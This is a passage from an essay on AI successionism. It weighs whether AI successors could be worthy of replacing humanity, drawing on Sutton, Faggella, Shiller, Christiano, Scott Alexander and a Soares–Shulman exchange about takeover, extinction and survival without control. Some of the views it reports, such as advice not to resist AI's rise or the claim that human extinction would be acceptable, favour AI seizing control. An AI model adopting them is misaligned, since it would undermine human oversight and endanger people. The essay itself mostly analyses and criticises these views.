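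Even if Sutton is right about all this, it shows only who will have power, and he accepts that the outcome could be bad. He thinks people should be proud of AI because living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designers can understand intelligence and improve it deliberately. He considers this shift to design one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, and in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he urges people to meet it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But present AI fits this description badly, because developers train models without understanding most of what happens inside them.

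Sutton says people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. Parents don't plan their children's careers, but they try to teach them honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, though he agreed that change should be voluntary. That condition rules out an AI that kills everyone. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton also advises humans not to resist the rise of AI, advice that is hard to reconcile with voluntary change.

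Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a higher standard. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. His podcast, The Trajectory, discusses which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised in New York, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether people should let AI carry the flame further if it can. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction.

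A researcher from a major AI company went further over drinks afterwards, saying it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. This argument is weak because a library of human text could also outlive us without experiencing anything.

The Vox article objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the universe would prefer a better species, since the universe has no preferences. But conscious AIs would also count as someone, so the objection doesn't show that their lives would be worthless.

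Successors might also preserve what Scheffler thinks people would miss if humanity ended. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial beings could provide a "collective afterlife", human-like lives that continue after we die and make our own lives more meaningful. If only AIs survived, a scientist might find cancer research pointless but still care about a theory of physics that they would one day complete.

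### The case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives. Shiller assumes that such beings can have every morally relevant trait that people have, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty, and that designers can leave out ageing, cruelty and impossible desires.

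Most people think it would be wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice changes who those generations are. Shiller sees no good reason to treat benefits to future generations differently from harms, so he argues that we should also accept a small sacrifice to make them much better off. The land and energy that support a human could instead support an artificial being with a better life, so he concludes that our children should be artificial.

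Shiller answers the objection that flaws give human life depth by arguing that designers could choose the most valuable flaws, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. He adds that if people are valuable because they add to the world's diversity, a few small communities would be enough to preserve that value. He admits that readers may take his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is wrong.

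His argument does not support an AI takeover. He rules out force and suicide, and wants humanity to dwindle over generations while living comfortably. The argument also applies only when people now alive would lose comparatively little.

*Eigenism* (2026) warns that if digital minds need fewer resources to run than humans and are easier to keep happy, the utilitarian goal of maximising total happiness seems to favour replacing humans, perhaps with a vast population of barely happy AIs. The paper answers that we should ask how new lives relate to the pattern of life that already exists. This won't persuade someone who accepts the total view, because on that view a happy life counts equally whatever it is related to.

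Humans and AIs would compete for only a tiny part of the available resources. If Greenblatt is right that keeping humans alive would take about a billionth of what an AI could eventually own, successors could create almost all the value they are capable of creating without killing anyone.

### Christiano's test

In 2018, Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning ones to which people could reasonably hand over the universe. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor's future must be worth more than:

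0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

This is a demanding standard. Christiano asked about the use of distant stars and galaxies and set aside what would happen to people on Earth.

Christiano separates two questions that people often confuse, whether an AI can suffer or flourish, so that we should care how we treat it, and whether the world would be good if the AI got what it wanted. A conscious AI that wanted only paperclips would deserve decent treatment but would fill the universe with paperclips. An unconscious AI that wanted to create happy beings could produce a much better future. He worries that companies will build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, and that anyone who doubts such an AI's goals will look like a monster.

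Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate as comparing them to children, as optimists do. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the galaxy maximising some goal that evolved from profit, and it isn't obvious that this would have any value.

He still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his example, which he calls implausible, people simulate an Earth on which evolution produces a civilisation. They could test whether its members were kind, particularly whether they would hand over control to another civilisation in the same position, and if they were, give them control of the real world. Such beings might be no worse than we are. One reader replied that they would be good successors only because their values happened to resemble ours. If so, the example offers little reassurance about AI that developers train in a completely different way.

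When pressed for a number, Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover 25 per cent of the value people would lose by building them. He thought further reflection could move this estimate to zero or above 90 per cent. He preferred aligned AI in any case, because it would let people keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice.

### Two stories about the future

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) contrasts two stories. In the optimistic one, AIs with recognisable hopes live peacefully beside humans for a while, and some merge with people. AIs and cyborgs then settle the galaxy, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. Their successors remember them fondly, argue about politics and make art that humans wouldn't understand. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious AI kills everyone, erases all records of human history and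 turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something between the two.

He cares whether the successors would be conscious, exist as separate individuals, and value art, science and philosophy. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to make better machines, but it would have no such reason to make music, which may be a by-product of how human brains work. Nobody knows whether consciousness comes with any advanced intelligence or only with a few kinds.

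Alexander doubts that merging with AI would keep humans involved. In chess, teams of grandmasters and engines could beat engines playing alone for only about ten years. Merging might also mean rewiring so much of the brain that it would no longer clearly belong to the same person.

Animals evolved to feel pain because it guides behaviour, and an indifferent AI might build workers that suffer if that were the most efficient way to control them. A galaxy full of such workers would be worse than either Alexander's pessimistic story or a galaxy full of paperclips.

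### When successors kill to inherit

AI successors could be conscious, kind and creative and still have killed eight billion people to replace humanity. Alexander compares this to an alien fleet coming to kill humanity and take the Earth. He argues that people would be right to fight back even if the aliens were wiser and more advanced. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't use force.

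Valuable successors could make extinction less of a loss, but the killing would be just as wrong. It is wrong to murder a lonely man to give his house to a happy family, even though the family's happiness would be real. Many countries began with conquest and massacre, and we don't conclude that the people born there centuries later have worthless lives.

The killing would also be evidence about what the successors were like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the AIs able to take over have values worth having. These AIs would kill everyone 5 per cent of the time, and the rest would do so 50 per cent of the time. If an AI did kill everyone, the chance that it had good values would be:

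0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9 per cent

So even someone who is hopeful about AI successors in general should be much less hopeful about those that exterminate us.

### Survival without control

An AI might instead keep humans alive but never let them decide their own future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone who builds AI at a large lab and expects this. He said it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that it was "much better" than his worst fear, that everyone might die.

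In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares allows that humans might get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. But he thinks this matters little compared with losing the "cosmic endowment", meaning all the resources of the reachable universe, which could have supported a wonderful civilisation. Shulman answers that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones die than about who controls the cosmic endowment. Soares guesses that they would change their minds on reflection.

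The ranking below shows why they disagree. It assumes that survivors live comfortably, that humans make good use of any control they keep, and that if humans survive without control, the AIs do nothing of value with the rest of the universe.

| Outcome | Counting only people now alive | Counting all future value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with control | 1st | 1st |
| Survival without control | 2nd | 3rd |
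| Extinction with valuable successors | Joint last | 2nd |
| Extinction with worthless successors | Joint last | 4th |

Extinction would take away the rest of the lives of people now alive, while survival without control might not shorten their lives at all. If all future value counts and humans keep a billionth of the universe, survival without control saves only a billionth of the value they could have had. But if the AIs in charge were valuable too, survival without control would rank second whether we count only people now alive or all future value, because it would add human lives to whatever the AIs achieved.

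Survival without control could also be better or worse than the table assumes. An AI that cared only about preserving the species might keep people unconscious in sealed containers, which would be little better than death. But survivors might one day regain control. Even a one in a million chance of recovering the whole future would be worth a thousand times as much as a guaranteed billionth of it, though a very wide capability gap could make the chance far smaller.

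Sutton points out that most people already have almost no influence over nuclear weapons or governments, so losing control to AI might change their daily lives less than they expect. But people can still vote or strike together, and many value living in a society that governs itself. People under an AI's control would also survive only as long as it spared them.

The two views can favour different safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a takeover, and that half of takeovers kill everyone. One project would cut the chance of a takeover to 18 per cent. Another would make AIs care slightly more about people, so that takeovers were just as likely but only a quarter of them killed everyone. The first project lowers the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 9, and the second lowers it to 5. Someone concerned with people now alive should choose the second,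 but someone who agrees with Soares should choose the first, because it gives humanity a better chance of keeping its future, while the second mostly affects whether humans survive losing it.
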